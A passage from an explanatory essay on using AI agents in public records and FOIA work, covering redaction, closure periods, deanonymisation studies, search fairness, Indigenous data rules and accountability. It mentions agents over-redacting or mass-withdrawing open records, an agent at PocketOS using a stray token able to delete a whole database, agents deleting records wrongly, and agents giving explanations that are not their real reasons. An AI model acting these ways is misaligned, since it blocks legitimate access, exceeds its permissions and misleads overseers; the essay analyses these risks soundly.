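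Faster release can be worth some needless redactions. Suppose records lose 5% of their remaining value to a requester each month. If people release them after a year and needlessly mask 5% of the useful content, the requester gets about 51% of the original value. If an AI releases them after a month but needlessly masks 15%, the requester gets 81%. But if the AI needlessly masks half of the useful content, the requester gets only 48%, which is worse than the slow release. The agencies' case therefore depends on how much they over-withhold, which they would need to publish along with their processing times.

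### What the law settles and what it leaves open

Legislators can decide which harms count in a disclosure decision. Sullivan found that FOIA would probably have let the department hide the names of Epstein's correspondents and refuse to review the foreign-language files as too burdensome. The department told a requester that the Epstein Act had produced a "much broader and less redacted release" than FOIA would have. Congress had weighed the interests in the same records differently in the two laws. An agent should follow the legislature's decision even if its operator would prefer a different one.

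Neither law states how certain an agency must be before it masks a passage. FOIA's privacy exemption favours release in close cases because it covers a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy, but it sets no exact threshold. The Epstein Act lets the department mask a victim's identity but does not address how to treat a woman who might be a victim. Congress's 30-day deadline also gave reviewers less time to avoid wrongly masking or wrongly releasing a passage.

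Congress or an agency could choose these weights openly. The agency could publish a ratio of H to B for each kind of information, estimate how many errors of each type would result, and invite comments before using the agent, much as NARA does with proposed retention schedules. Federal policy does not yet encourage agencies to do this. A 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget calls for extra steps when agencies use "high-impact" AI, but it does not presume that FOIA processing is high-impact, which Marshall considers a mistake.

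A ratio alone would not protect everyone, because the benefits of release are spread over millions of readers while a few people bear the harm of a leak. If an agency only added up benefits and harms, the mild curiosity of enough readers could outweigh one survivor's safety. This is a strong case for setting fixed limits, such as never releasing a known victim's name without consent, and using a ratio only in doubtful cases. Survivors and journalists would still propose different ratios, and no calculation can choose between them. If the agency doesn't choose one publicly, whoever configures its software will do so out of public view.

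## Embargoes and closure periods

If an agency considers a record too sensitive to release now, it can commit to releasing it later by setting an embargo, or closure period, that ends on a set date or at a named event such as a death. For example, the email about the bridge repair contains a contractor's prices and a line about an inspector's sick leave. An archive could close the whole email for 30 years, or combine an embargo with redaction by masking only the line about sick leave until the inspector dies.

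Security classification restricts a record to people with clearance because disclosure could harm defence or foreign relations. An archive can't open a classified record just because the archive's closure period has ended. A legal hold stops an office from destroying a record but doesn't determine who may read it. An agent that confused these restrictions might publish a record when a lawsuit ended or destroy one when an embargo expired.

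### Why closure periods differ

Most of the harms that justify closing a record shrink with time, but at different speeds. A contractor's prices help its rivals only until the market changes, and advice to a minister is most sensitive while the minister is still deciding, but medical details can hurt someone for life. The National Archives' *Principles for determining the access status of records on transfer* (2016) therefore tells UK departments to limit how long records stay closed, and it rejects requests for permanent closure.

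The law also sets dates after which an agency can no longer use a particular reason to withhold a record. The UK limits are in *Part VI Historical records and records in Public Record Office* of the UK act. The American limits are in FOIA and in NARA's regulations (eCFR, *General Restrictions*). The table applies these limits to a record created in 2026.

| Reason for withholding | Limit | Reason normally lapses |
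|---|---|---|
| UK: policy advice or legal privilege | 20 years | January 2047 |
| UK: commercial interests | 30 years | January 2057 |
| UK: honours | 60 years | January 2087 |
| UK: law enforcement | 100 years | January 2127 |
| US: internal deliberation | 25 years | 2051 |
| US: highly personal information | 75 years | 2101 |

An agent would have to count these years correctly. Under the UK act, every document in a file takes the date of the newest one, so a letter added to the bridge file in 2031 would delay the lapse by five years. The American limit on the deliberative privilege depends on the date of the request, according to the wording quoted in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 5*. If someone requests a 24-year-old record and the agency takes three years to answer, the agency can still use the privilege, but it could not if the person had first asked when the record was 25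 years old.

The UK's 20-year deadline for transferring records is separate from any closure period, and some records are still closed when they reach the archive. According to the National Archives, a department can also get permission to keep a record, usually for up to ten more years at a time. The government shortened the deadline from 30 years by having departments transfer two years' worth of records each year from 2013 to 2022.

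NARA's 75-year restriction covers only highly personal information about a living individual that is not known to have been made public and that relates to events less than 75 years old. The head of NARA can open particular records sooner if enough time has passed to protect living people's privacy. He or she has a similar power over six of the other eight grounds for restriction, but not over classified information or information that another statute protects.

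UK archives usually close personal information for the subject's lifetime, but they seldom know when the subject will die. The National Archives assumes a lifespan of 100 years, which it calls a convenient estimate. When an adult's age is unknown, it often assumes they were 16, which gives a closure period of 84 years. If the inspector was actually 50 in 2026, the line about sick leave would stay closed until 2110, when the inspector would be 134.

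### The Bush emails and the year 2084

The George W. Bush Presidential Library holds over 200 million emails, according to its *Electronic Records*. The 2084 date that Baron and Wilczek give for emails containing personal information comes from adding 75 years to January 2009, when Bush left office. Someone who was 30 in 2009 would be 105 in 2084.

Other parts of the same emails become available much earlier. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can request a president's records five years after the president leaves office. According to American Oversight, a departing president can restrict six categories of records, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. Advice to Bush about Iraq therefore lost that protection in January 2021, while a remark about an adviser's illness in the same email could stay closed for another 63 years. Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records*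 (2026) reports that the Trump administration has argued that the act violates the separation of powers, though a White House spokesperson promised a "rigorous" retention programme.

In practice, many of these emails stay closed because there are too few reviewers. One request, numbered 2014, sought records about two detainees, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and Abu Zubaydah. In a notice numbered 2025, NARA proposed to open 82% of the 10,107 items it had processed (6,962 in full and 1,327 in part), more than half a century before 2084. Emails about detainees aren't typical of the collection, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

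Records also stay closed past their opening date if somebody still has to check them. In 2026, NARA finished reviewing 156 pages on the Iraq surge that it had closed under the Presidential Records Act, and proposed to open all of them. The act's restrictions had expired by January 2021, so the pages had waited about five more years. Even a simple program could have put them in the review queue on the day the restrictions ended.

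### Fixed dates and continuous review

An archive can open a closed record on a set date or keep reviewing whether the reason for closing it still holds. PRONI's *Sensitivity Reviews of Digital Records*, guidance from Northern Ireland's public record office, includes both methods. Departments enter "Open in" with a year if the exemption lapses automatically, and "Review in" with a year if it doesn't. A named reviewer makes the recommendation and a second official signs it.

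A fixed date takes almost no work to apply. Historians can plan around it, anyone can check whether the archive has kept to it, and a later government can't quietly postpone it because a file has become awkward. But it relies on crude guesses, such as how long the inspector will live.

An agent could replace these guesses with monthly checks on whether the inspector had died, the contract had ended or the prices had appeared elsewhere. It could then propose opening each passage once the reason for closing it no longer applied. People can't do this for millions of records, which is why UK departments usually wait about ten years between reviews.

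But frequent reviews give an agent more chances to open a record too early, and nobody can undo the disclosure. Suppose each annual review has a 0.5% chance of wrongly opening a record that should stay closed for 50 years. If the errors are independent, the chance that the record opens early is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. A model that repeated the same judgment every year would make fewer such mistakes, but it could also keep a harmless record closed forever by accepting the same doubtful reason for closure at every review.

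The case for continuous review by agents still rests on argument, but human review has shown how review without a deadline can go wrong. The UK's National Archives can withdraw records that are already open and mark them "access under review". McClean reports in *Access under review* that more than 23,000 documents had this status in November 2023. The archive reclosed 470 records that year, compared with 45 in 2019. Members of the public requested six of those closures and a government department requested one, so almost all the requests came from inside the archive. In one case, the archive closed records of a 1935 trial to protect the defendant's child, who had been dead for 16 years. An agent with access to death records might have prevented that mistake.

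Under the National Archives' *Reclosure Policy*, last reviewed in October 2025, staff do not go looking for records to close. An agent could search all the digitised records in a few days, and a cautious one could withdraw more in a week than the panel that decides reclosure cases could consider in years. Some of those withdrawals may well be justified, since older release rules gave living people less protection.

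The Ministry of Defence conducted an even larger review of nuclear files that had been open at the National Archives. In January 2021, it announced that requests for the files were a disproportionate burden. By October 2025, it had returned over 70,000 files to readers, and fewer than 4,000 of the last 9,000 or so were still outstanding, according to its *Review of nuclear archive records* (2025). Researchers therefore lost access for years to tens of thousands of files that the ministry eventually found it could release.

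Training could make an agent bad at judging when to open records. FCDO Services' *Using AI to process digital records* describes a tool that learned from reviewers' past decisions on Foreign Office files, which departments usually release after about 15 years. A model trained mainly on files of one age would have few examples to learn from of how sensitivity fades over the next fifty years.

An archive could combine the two designs by setting a final date for opening a record and letting an agent propose an earlier one, subject to a person's approval. The record would open on the final date unless a named official gave a reason for extending the closure and set a new date. This would prevent an agent's inaction from keeping the record closed indefinitely, although an official could still keep it closed by approving every extension.

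### What a promise to an interviewee is worth

Some records exist only because an archive promised to keep them closed. Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former paramilitaries about the conflict in Northern Ireland. *Archives Beyond the Pale* (George, 2013) explains that the project promised to use nothing from an interview until the interviewee consented or died. The promise mattered because the Irish Republican Army could kill people for breaking its code of silence.

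In May 2011, US prosecutors subpoenaed Boston College's interviews with two former IRA members, Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price, on behalf of the British authorities. Police were investigating the 1972 disappearance of Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten. The college handed over Hughes's interviews because he had died, but asked a court to reject the subpoena for those of Price, who was still alive. A second set of subpoenas in August sought other IRA members' interviews.

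The court ruled against the college in December, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012 after two of the project's researchers challenged it. A case summary by Decisis lists the competing concerns, including the chilling effect on academic research and the public interest in prosecuting crime. It also notes that the contracts with interviewees did not expressly include the college's limit on its promise. Justia's *United States v. Trs. of Boston College* (2013) describes how the judges in a separate appeal reduced an order for 85 interviews because several had nothing to do with the subpoena. The college still had to release 11, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

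The promise therefore kept out ordinary readers but could not block a court order for relevant evidence. It also protected only the speaker. Hughes had talked about other people's activities as well as his own, and those people could still be alive when his death opened his interviews. The project's director published the interviews in a book, which seemed to offer new evidence about McConville's death and drew attention to the archive.

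If an archive lets an agent open an interview whenever the risk seems low, a promise to keep it closed until the interviewee dies loses much of its value. The interviewee would have to trust the judgment of software that may not exist yet. An agent should therefore not open a record before the promised date, even if waiting seems pointless. If a subpoena arrives, the agent should preserve the record and alert the archive's lawyers, without releasing anything itself.

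Archives could also tell interviewees plainly that a court may override the promise. Some would then refuse to speak, and their accounts would be lost. George asks whether archivists should seek an "archival privilege" similar to attorney-client privilege, but US courts have been reluctant to create new privileges.

### When open records stop being obscure

An open record can still give the people in it some privacy if it is hard to find or to connect with a name. This protection is called practical obscurity. An archive that opened a box of anonymised case files in 1995 could assume that few readers would travel to see them and that hardly any would spend weeks identifying the people in them.

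AI agents have made it cheap to identify people from anonymised records. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known, removed the identifying details from their profiles and asked an agent to identify the users. It correctly named 226 (67%) and wrongly named 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, an attempt on 10,000 anonymised case files would cost at most $40,000. The agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is in cost.

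*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 synthetic interviews based on real people. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Masking names and similar details was a weak defence. In a sample of transcripts where models had identified the person, at least one model could still do so in 85% after masking.

Both studies probably overstate the danger to someone like the benefits claimant, because they used people who had published a lot about themselves online. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites an earlier test in which language models posed little risk to well-anonymised Swiss court rulings, though the researchers who ran that test warned that this could change. None of these tests used old archival files, so the size of the risk there is unknown.

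A closure date set in 2005 reflects the search tools of that time, and better search has since weakened one reason for closing records and strengthened another. The National Archives counts information as public only if people can get it in practice, "not just in theory". AI search lets people find more old newspapers and court reports, so an archive has less reason to close a file that repeats them. But it also makes opening the file more harmful to a living person whom nobody would previously have found.

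### How indexes and models can reveal closed records

Anything made from a closed record, such as a catalogue entry or a search index, can reveal what the record contains. The National Archives occasionally withholds part of a catalogue entry because the description itself is sensitive. A search engine can disclose sensitive information without displaying any text from the record. If a search for a claimant's name and "depression" returns "one closed record", the reader has probably learned the diagnosis. An agent could repeat the search with 200 medical conditions in a few minutes.

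Summaries are harder to control, because an agent that has read both open and closed files may mix them in one answer. Privacy instructions help only partly. When Wen and Li added them, the rate at which models correctly identified people fell from 75% to 22% on the transcripts tested. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it, and 58% of those answers still described the person's distinguishing details. It is safer to give a public search agent no access to closed records and to build a separate index for staff.

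A model trained on closed records may also memorise parts of them. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) presents a method that stops models adapted to medical reports and court judgments from memorising direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones. The method gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness among those compared. Wen and Li found that three models could name 15% to 28% of their interview subjects without a web search, so models do retain facts about individuals, though presumably from public text. Neither study tested a model trained on an archive's closed records, so the case for treating such a model as a leak risk still rests on analogy.

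If the analogy holds, an archive should keep a model closed until all its training records are open. A model trained on a million Bush emails would have to stay closed until 2084 if even one of those emails were closed until then. The archive could train a public model on open records alone and retrain it as more records open.

Tools for sensitivity review are harder to handle because they have to learn from the passages that reviewers withheld. FCDO Services has worked with the Treasury to see whether its system could also review Treasury records. FCDO Services doesn't explain whether the Treasury would receive a model already trained on Foreign Office files. If it did, the model could carry closed diplomatic material to the Treasury.

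## Equal access to records

Anyone has a formal right to request a US federal record and to read what an archive has opened. Practical access is the ability to learn that a record exists, find it, get it in time to use it, and understand it. Suppose an archive has opened the emails in which a supervisor told a caseworker to refuse every disability claim that lacked a medical form. A claimant who was refused has the same right to read them as a historian does, but knows only that the refusal letter cited "insufficient evidence". A keyword search for that phrase returns thousands of similar letters and misses the emails, which don't contain it.

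Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same request to 248 state agencies across the United States and found that the strictness of a state's transparency law only partly explained how much information agencies provided. An agency's function, mission and leadership also mattered.

### Access decisions that refuse nobody

When an agency refuses a request, the requester usually gets a letter and can appeal, but the requester gets no notice when a search engine puts the right record on page 40. If a search matches 4,000 emails and the reader opens only the first 20, the ranking in effect determines which 3,980 the reader will not see.

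Engineers often measure how well a search system ranks records with a score called NDCG. A relevant record in position i adds 1 ÷ log₂(i + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. If only one record is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first and 0.29 when it comes tenth. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) reports NDCG scores for searches of 500,000 passages from Swiss newspapers printed between 1762 and 2001. Over 384 questions, keyword search scored 0.66, and an AI system that searched by meaning and then reordered the results scored 0.87. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the gain might differ for members of the public.

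Search also depends on how accurately software has transcribed the page. On a sample from the same newspapers, one widely used text-recognition program got about 26% of words wrong, while the best combination of another program and a language model got 5% wrong. If errors occur independently from word to word, an exact search for a two-word name would find roughly 55% of its appearances in the first text and 90% in the second. Some smaller language models made the text worse by adding words that weren't on the page.

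These gains may not reach every collection. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) finds that Black newspapers are under-represented in text-recognition benchmarks, which also tend to ignore page layout. A developer could therefore raise a program's score without making those newspapers easier to search.

Language and speed also affect access. A reply full of legal terms is little help to someone who can't interpret them. Records that arrive after a claimant's deadline to appeal may be useless, even if the office has redacted nothing.

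### How an assistant could help people without lawyers

An AI assistant could let the claimant describe the problem in ordinary words, then look for emails about missing forms, explain what the supervisor's reply meant and draft a request for related records. People who work with collections also want this kind of help. In *Conversational AI-Enhanced Exploration System to Query Large-Scale Digitised Collections* (2026), a participant in the design of a natural history museum's system says, "I usually have to ask someone to interrogate the data."

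An assistant could also supply phrases that lawyers use by habit. The Brechner FOI Project's *Study* (2025) summarises an experiment in which some letters to records clerks mentioned the freedom of information law and others did not. Mentioning the law raised the response rate from 23% to 48% for large requests and from 53% to 66% for small ones. Software can easily add a mention of the law to everyone's letter, although it may work less well once every letter contains it.

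The main danger is a confident wrong answer. If the assistant's search fails and it tells the claimant that no such emails exist, the claimant will probably stop looking. The assistant should show which collections it searched, link to the originals, and say when it found nothing rather than claim that nothing exists.

### Who could get worse answers

Human staff already serve people unequally. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017) emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public services in the United States. Senders with black-sounding names were almost 4 percentage points less likely to get an answer than senders with white-sounding names.

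AI librarians have done better on a narrower test. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) tested three small open models on 15,000 library enquiries whose signatures suggested the sender's sex and ethnicity. The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the sender's group from the reply. If the models wrote alike to everyone, the guesses should be no better than chance. For race and ethnicity, none of 18 tests found a significant difference. For sex, one model playing an academic librarian opened with "Dear" and the person's name in 66% of replies to women and 48% of replies to men. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models, also found no difference by race.

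These results are encouraging, but the 2026 classifiers used only the frequencies of 50 common words, so they could not detect whether one person got a useful book and another got an invented one. The enquiries were also all in standard English.

Fluency seems to matter more than names. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 models on 190,911 variants of real writing requests and found that the least fluent prompts got much lower-quality responses than the most fluent. The models didn't copy misspellings, but they mirrored weak vocabulary and organisation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 and two other models made more mistakes and withheld information more often when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or foreign. Those models are old, and newer ones may have improved.

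Readers who don't use English at all may fare worse. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites higher error rates in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. Letting a model search before it answers doesn't reliably close such gaps. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions from many cultures, web search raised two models' scores by 4 to 5 percentage points, but a third model still scored only 18.5% with search, partly because local sources were poorly indexed. None of these tests measured whether different people could find the right record in an archive, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

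An agent could also treat people differently because it has looked them up. *Googling the Requester* describes an experiment with nearly 700 Brazilian municipalities. The requests identified requesters only by undistinctive names, email addresses and ID numbers, yet those with an institutional affiliation that officials could find online received a fifth more responses.

Officials may do this to avoid trouble. Cicatiello, De Simone and colleagues argue in *Response, awareness and requester identity in FOI law* (2024) that officials weigh the work of answering against the risk that an ignored requester will challenge them. Suppose answering takes 5 hours, a lawsuit takes 200, and 1% of ordinary requesters would sue if ignored, compared with 10% of lawyers. Ignoring an ordinary requester then leads to 2 hours of work on average, and ignoring a lawyer leads to 20. An agent told only to save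 staff time would answer the lawyer and ignore ordinary requesters. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told CJR that litigation is already "the dividing line" between requests that agencies process and those they don't.

Cicatiello and colleagues suggest a national website that removes requesters' names before forwarding their requests and monitors the replies. An agency could build its agent the same way, with a separate program to handle identity when it matters, such as when people ask for their own files.

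### Testing an agent with matched requests

Past requests can't show whether an agent is fair, because different people ask for different things. MuckRock analysed over 45,000 requests and found that predicted ethnicity made little difference to response times. The exception was that people with names predicted to be Hispanic generally got their records faster, but they may have asked for records that were easier to provide.

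A paired test removes this problem by sending requests that differ in only one respect. Cicatiello and colleagues asked 307 Italian municipalities how many electronic identity cards they had issued in 2018. Each municipality received one of four versions, chosen at random: a plain request, one signed by a lawyer, one citing the law, or one with both. Requesters who showed legal expertise got all the information 62% of the time, compared with 51% for plain requesters. A count of replies would suggest that plain requesters did better, because municipalities left about a fifth of their requests unanswered, compared with 31% of the others.

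The results also differed by region, which the national average doesn't show. In the north, the rate of complete disclosure was 44% for plain requests and between 69% and 77% for the other types of request. In the south, it was 61% for plain requests and between 45% and 50% for the other types, though that drop could be due to chance.

An AI agent is easier to test than a town hall, because testers can give it every version of the same question and clear its memory in between. They should start with records they know exist, then change only the name, the fluency of the English or the language. For each version, they should compare:

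- whether the agent found the right record, and how high it ranked it
- whether it released all of the record, part of it or nothing
- whether its explanation was accurate and understandable
- how long it took, and whether it demanded identification, a reason or a fee

Suppose testers ask each of 1,000 questions twice, once in fluent English and once in less fluent English. The agent finds the right record for both versions of 760 questions, only the fluent version of 90, only the less fluent version of 50, and neither version of 100. Its success rate is 85% for fluent English and 81% for less fluent English. If fluency made no difference, the 140 questions with mixed results should split about 70 to 70, and a split as uneven as 90 to 50 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. With only 100 questions, the same rates would give a split of 9 to 5, which could easily occur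 by chance.

### Whether equal access means the same access

An official who gives everyone the same access can't favour friends. Italy's original 1990 access law required people to show a legally relevant reason for their request, and later reforms created a right of access that doesn't require one.

Identical service can leave people with unequal access. For example, a Spanish speaker may get less from an English-only search page than an English speaker does. An archive can fix this by offering the same records in different forms, such as a translation or a version that works with a screen reader.

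Sometimes people should also see different records. The claimant may read their own medical details, which the office would mask for a journalist. The claimant's relationship to the record justifies the difference, and is a better reason than fame or readiness to sue. Many Indigenous communities argue that a whole community can have such a relationship.

### Community authority over records

Suppose an anthropologist recorded a sacred ceremony without the community's permission, and a museum now holds the recordings. The anthropologist may own the copyright, which eventually expires. Privacy law mostly protects living individuals, so it may not help a community that regards the songs as collectively owned.

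The CARE Principles address such cases. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, present them as a complement to the FAIR principles, which aim to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* summarises the four:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should be able to benefit from the data.
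- **Authority to control:** others must respect their authority over it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data must be open about how their work helps Indigenous peoples govern themselves and benefit as a group.
- **Ethics:** from the data's collection onwards, the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples should come first.

The First Archivist Circle's *Protocols for Native American Archival Materials* (2007) applies similar ideas to archives. Its contributors, 19 archivists, librarians, scholars and curators, hold that Native American communities have "primary rights" over culturally sensitive materials affiliated with them. They want archives to consult the community before allowing access, and to proceed without its input only if a good-faith attempt to contact it gets no reply. They also want catalogue entries corrected, because outdated or derogatory terms make records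 harder to find. A US community usually can't legally force an archive to restrict material, but the Society of American Archivists endorsed the Protocols as an external standard in 2018, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *About the Protocols for Native American Archival Materials*.

Archivists who believe in open access may object that no group should control what others can learn. The First Archivist Circle replies that archives already restrict some records, including classified ones. Closing records is therefore compatible with archival practice, but this doesn't settle who should decide to close them. A community can't always give detailed reasons for a closure, because explaining why a rite is secret may reveal part of it.

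Historians worry that a restriction could hide the mistakes of a community's leaders, who may disagree with its other members. Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data broadly enough to include records that governments create about Indigenous people and territories. If authority over all these records included the power to close them, it could keep historians from studying how officials treated a community and keep its members from using the evidence. The case for community control is therefore strongest for sacred knowledge that outsiders took without consent, and weakest for records of how anyone used public power.

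Some archives let people view sensitive records but restrict copying. In 1991, Northern Arizona University's Cline Library agreed with the Hopi Tribe not to reproduce sensitive ceremonial images without written permission, but readers can still see them in person. The American Philosophical Society (2014) adopted a similar rule for material that communities identify as sensitive. These rules keep the material off the internet and still allow research, but only by people who can travel to the archive.

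### What an agent needs to honour community rules

An agent can't follow a rule that exists only in a curator's memory. Traditional Knowledge labels, from the organisation Local Contexts, let communities attach their conditions to a digital record. Local Contexts' *TK Labels* explains that these conditions may concern sacred material, the reader's gender or the season of use. Software can already read the labels, since *CARE Principles and Data Repositories* includes code that retrieves a community's name and the text of its labels.

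Local Contexts describes its labels as educative and informational. A label doesn't lock a file, so the archive and the community must agree on what the agent should do when it finds one. Under a rule like the Cline Library's, the agent should also treat a transcription or a detailed summary as a copy. Local Contexts' *Integration Partner Guide* (2025) covers labels that change and records that carry labels from several communities. The agent should check for updated labels before every release and refer conflicting ones to a person.

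Access conditions based on gender are harder to apply. The agent would be profiling readers if it guessed their gender from their names, and it can't verify their answers if it asks. A community representative should decide how to handle requests for records with these conditions.

Te Papa's experiment with using a language model to assign the museum's records to retention classes shows how consultation can shape a project before the model receives any records. Watkins and Twist knew that the archive held a lot of information about Māori, and the museum's AI policy covered Māori rights and interests. They took their proposal to Amber Aranui, the museum's curator of mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge), who reviewed it and discussed the cultural and privacy risks. The team then withheld provenance notes and the names of associated people and places from the model.

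This was a sensible precaution, since the model ran on an outside company's platform. But those fields are also the most likely to show which iwi (tribe) has an interest in a record, so an agent without them could not identify whom to consult. A museum could keep the fields on its own computers and have a separate program flag affected records. Aranui's review was also internal, and Watkins and Twist mention no discussion with iwi. Authority to control, in the CARE sense, would require the museum to respect a decision by the people concerned, including a refusal.

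Automation could also turn consultation into a formality, for example if an agent sent 5,000 letters to a small tribal office overnight and treated silence as permission. The First Archivist Circle expects that reaching an understanding may take months and building trust may take years. The archive should therefore send only as many enquiries as the community agrees to handle, and keep the other records closed in the meantime.

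### When automated requests crowd out other people

Automated requests can overwhelm a FOIA office in the same way. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands of requests in 2024, sometimes several in a minute, according to CJR. Metric Media, a network of more than a thousand sites of automatically generated articles, has also filed thousands of public records requests for material such as voter rolls and school curricula.

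Nobody knows how many records requests AI writes. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) includes a survey of 193 current and recent federal FOIA workers. 46% said they had received AI-generated requests, and 50% didn't know whether they had. Most of those who had received them thought such requests made up 10% or less of the total. One worker reported getting 100 requests within seconds.

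Suggested remedies included deleting AI-generated requests, requiring proof that the requester is human, and capping the number of requests per person. But staff mentioned formal language, odd wording and nearly correct legal citations among the signs of AI. The claimant's letter could have all of these if an assistant helped write it, or if the claimant was writing in a second language.

Even a fairly accurate filter would block many such people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are automated, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 900. It would block 135 requests, 45 of them legitimate. Tests that ask users to prove they are human can also exclude disabled people. The subcommittee points out that letter-writing software has existed for decades and that the real problem may be the volume of requests, regardless of who or what writes them. It recommends only that agencies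 assess whether they have enough staff and technology, and it doesn't endorse a ban.

An agency can deal with volume by changing the order in which it answers requests, without judging whether a request is worthy or who wrote it. Suppose it closes 50 requests a week, and one organisation files 1,000 just before 100 individuals file one each. If the agency answers in order of arrival, the individuals wait 20 to 22 weeks. If it takes one request from each requester in turn, all the individuals get answers in just over two weeks, and the organisation gets its last answer in week 22 instead of week 20.

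If an agency takes turns among requesters, an organisation could get extra turns by filing under hundreds of names, and a legal aid clinic with 200 clients would get only one turn unless the agency counted each client separately. Connecticut has a harsher rule that lets officials ignore a "vexatious" requester for up to a year, though CJR reports that the state has rarely used it. An agency could save time more safely by having an agent group duplicate requests and then publishing the records that people ask for repeatedly. Federal law already requires agencies to publish such records, but Harper says that they often don't.

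## Who may decide and who answers for the decision

Someone accountable for a decision has a duty to explain it to a person or body entitled to ask, accept their judgment, and put things right if the decision was wrong. An AI agent can cause an outcome without being accountable for it. If an agent in a benefits office deletes emails about disability claims while a claimant is still appealing a refusal, it has caused the loss, but it can't reopen the claim, and no tribunal can call it to account. The claimant needs an official who can explain why the office let software delete emails about open claims, someone independent who can decide whether that was acceptable, and a manager with the power to reconsider the refusal.

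Without a log of which files the agent deleted, when, and with whose approval, an official would struggle to explain the loss. But if a records officer's name appears beside each of 10,000 deletions, the log shows only that the officer clicked a button, not whether the officer read anything or had time to.

### Who answers for a disposal under US law

Under the Federal Records Act, several officials share responsibility for destroying records. The table lists the steps of a disposal in order, with an AI agent placed at each one.

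| Step | Who does it now | What an agent could do | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a schedule | Agency records officer | Draft classes and retention periods | Agency head |
| Approve the schedule | NARA, after public comment | Summarise the records and the comments | Head of NARA |
| Pick the records that are due | Staff of the office | Match records to classes and check for holds | Agency head |
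| Delete them | Technical staff or a contractor | Run the deletion | Agency head |
| Report a wrongful loss | Agency head | Compare the approved list with what is missing | Agency head |

An agent could do most of this work without changing who answers for it, as shown in the last column. When historians challenged the schedule for immigration detention records, the judge ruled against NARA partly because it had not answered significant public comments. If an agent had summarised the comments and left out the historians' objections, NARA would still have been at fault, because it had the duty to consider them.

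Under criminal law, a person who wilfully and unlawfully destroys a federal record can go to prison for up to three years. An AI agent can't commit this crime, and an officer who approved its list of records to destroy in good faith hasn't committed it either. So there may be nobody to prosecute, but the agency must still report the loss to NARA and explain it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that accountability can fail more completely than this. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns as it operates, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Applied to the deleted emails, the argument goes:

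1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody could foresee or control this deletion. The developer had never seen the office's files, and the records officer didn't know how the model would interpret them.
3. The agent isn't responsible, because it can't owe anyone an explanation, bear punishment or pay compensation.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

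The usual reply is that whoever authorised the agent remains answerable, because they controlled its access and could foresee the kind of mistake it would make. Officials who give an agent access to a million emails can predict that it will sometimes delete the wrong one, even if they cannot predict which.

The argument also equates accountability with blame. Agency heads answer for mistakes by clerks they have never met, and employers often have to pay for damage their employees do at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. These duties come with the position. Nobody may deserve blame for the lost emails, but the office still owes the claimant an explanation and a fair decision.

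This reply is convincing when somebody clearly authorised the agent. It is harder to apply when the agent got its power by accident, as at PocketOS, where the agent found a token that could delete the whole database. The company had created the token, the hosting provider had made it so powerful, and other firms had built the agent and its model, so each could blame another. An institution can avoid this dispute by naming one official in advance who answers for everything the agent's accounts can reach, including by mistake. That official has a good reason to look for stray tokens. The official should also be senior enough to stop the project or pay for more checks. Otherwise a junior records officer could take the blame for a system other people chose.

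Officials can't explain a decision if a contractor keeps its AI's method secret. The Brechner FOI Project summarises proposals by Ronald Capaldi, who wants regular audits of the algorithms agencies use in FOIA work. He also wants to clarify FOIA's trade secrets exemption so that agencies can't use it to hide how a contractor's AI handles requests.

### Three ways to divide the work on a FOIA request

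A single FOIA request involves clerical work, searching and legal judgment, so it is a good test of how much an agent should do alone. Baron and Wilczek would give the agent the most freedom. Agencies must already appoint FOIA public liaisons to help requesters in disputes, but there are too few of them to follow every request. Baron and Wilczek imagine an AI liaison for each request. In their 13-step outline, the agent agrees on the scope with the requester, searches the agency's systems, and shows the requester a sample of the records with its reasons for withholding anything. If the requester objects, the agent prepares another sample. It eventually writes the final decision and remains available during an appeal.

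One objection is that nobody can see how such an agent reaches its decisions. Baron and Wilczek reply that human review is also opaque, because requesters face long delays and then get letters that leave out much about the search and the redactions. They add that lawyers have used machine learning to find documents in hundreds of reported lawsuits, and that the other side has rarely asked for a hearing on whether the method was fair.

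The point about human review is a good one, since someone who now gets a form letter would probably learn more from an agent that answers questions. But an agent can write a clear explanation that isn't the real reason for its decision. Officials can do this too, but a court can make them repeat the explanation under oath. The evidence from lawsuits is weaker because companies' lawyers can negotiate how the other side searches and demand test results, while most people who file FOIA requests have no lawyer. Baron and Wilczek accept that private litigation and public services differ.

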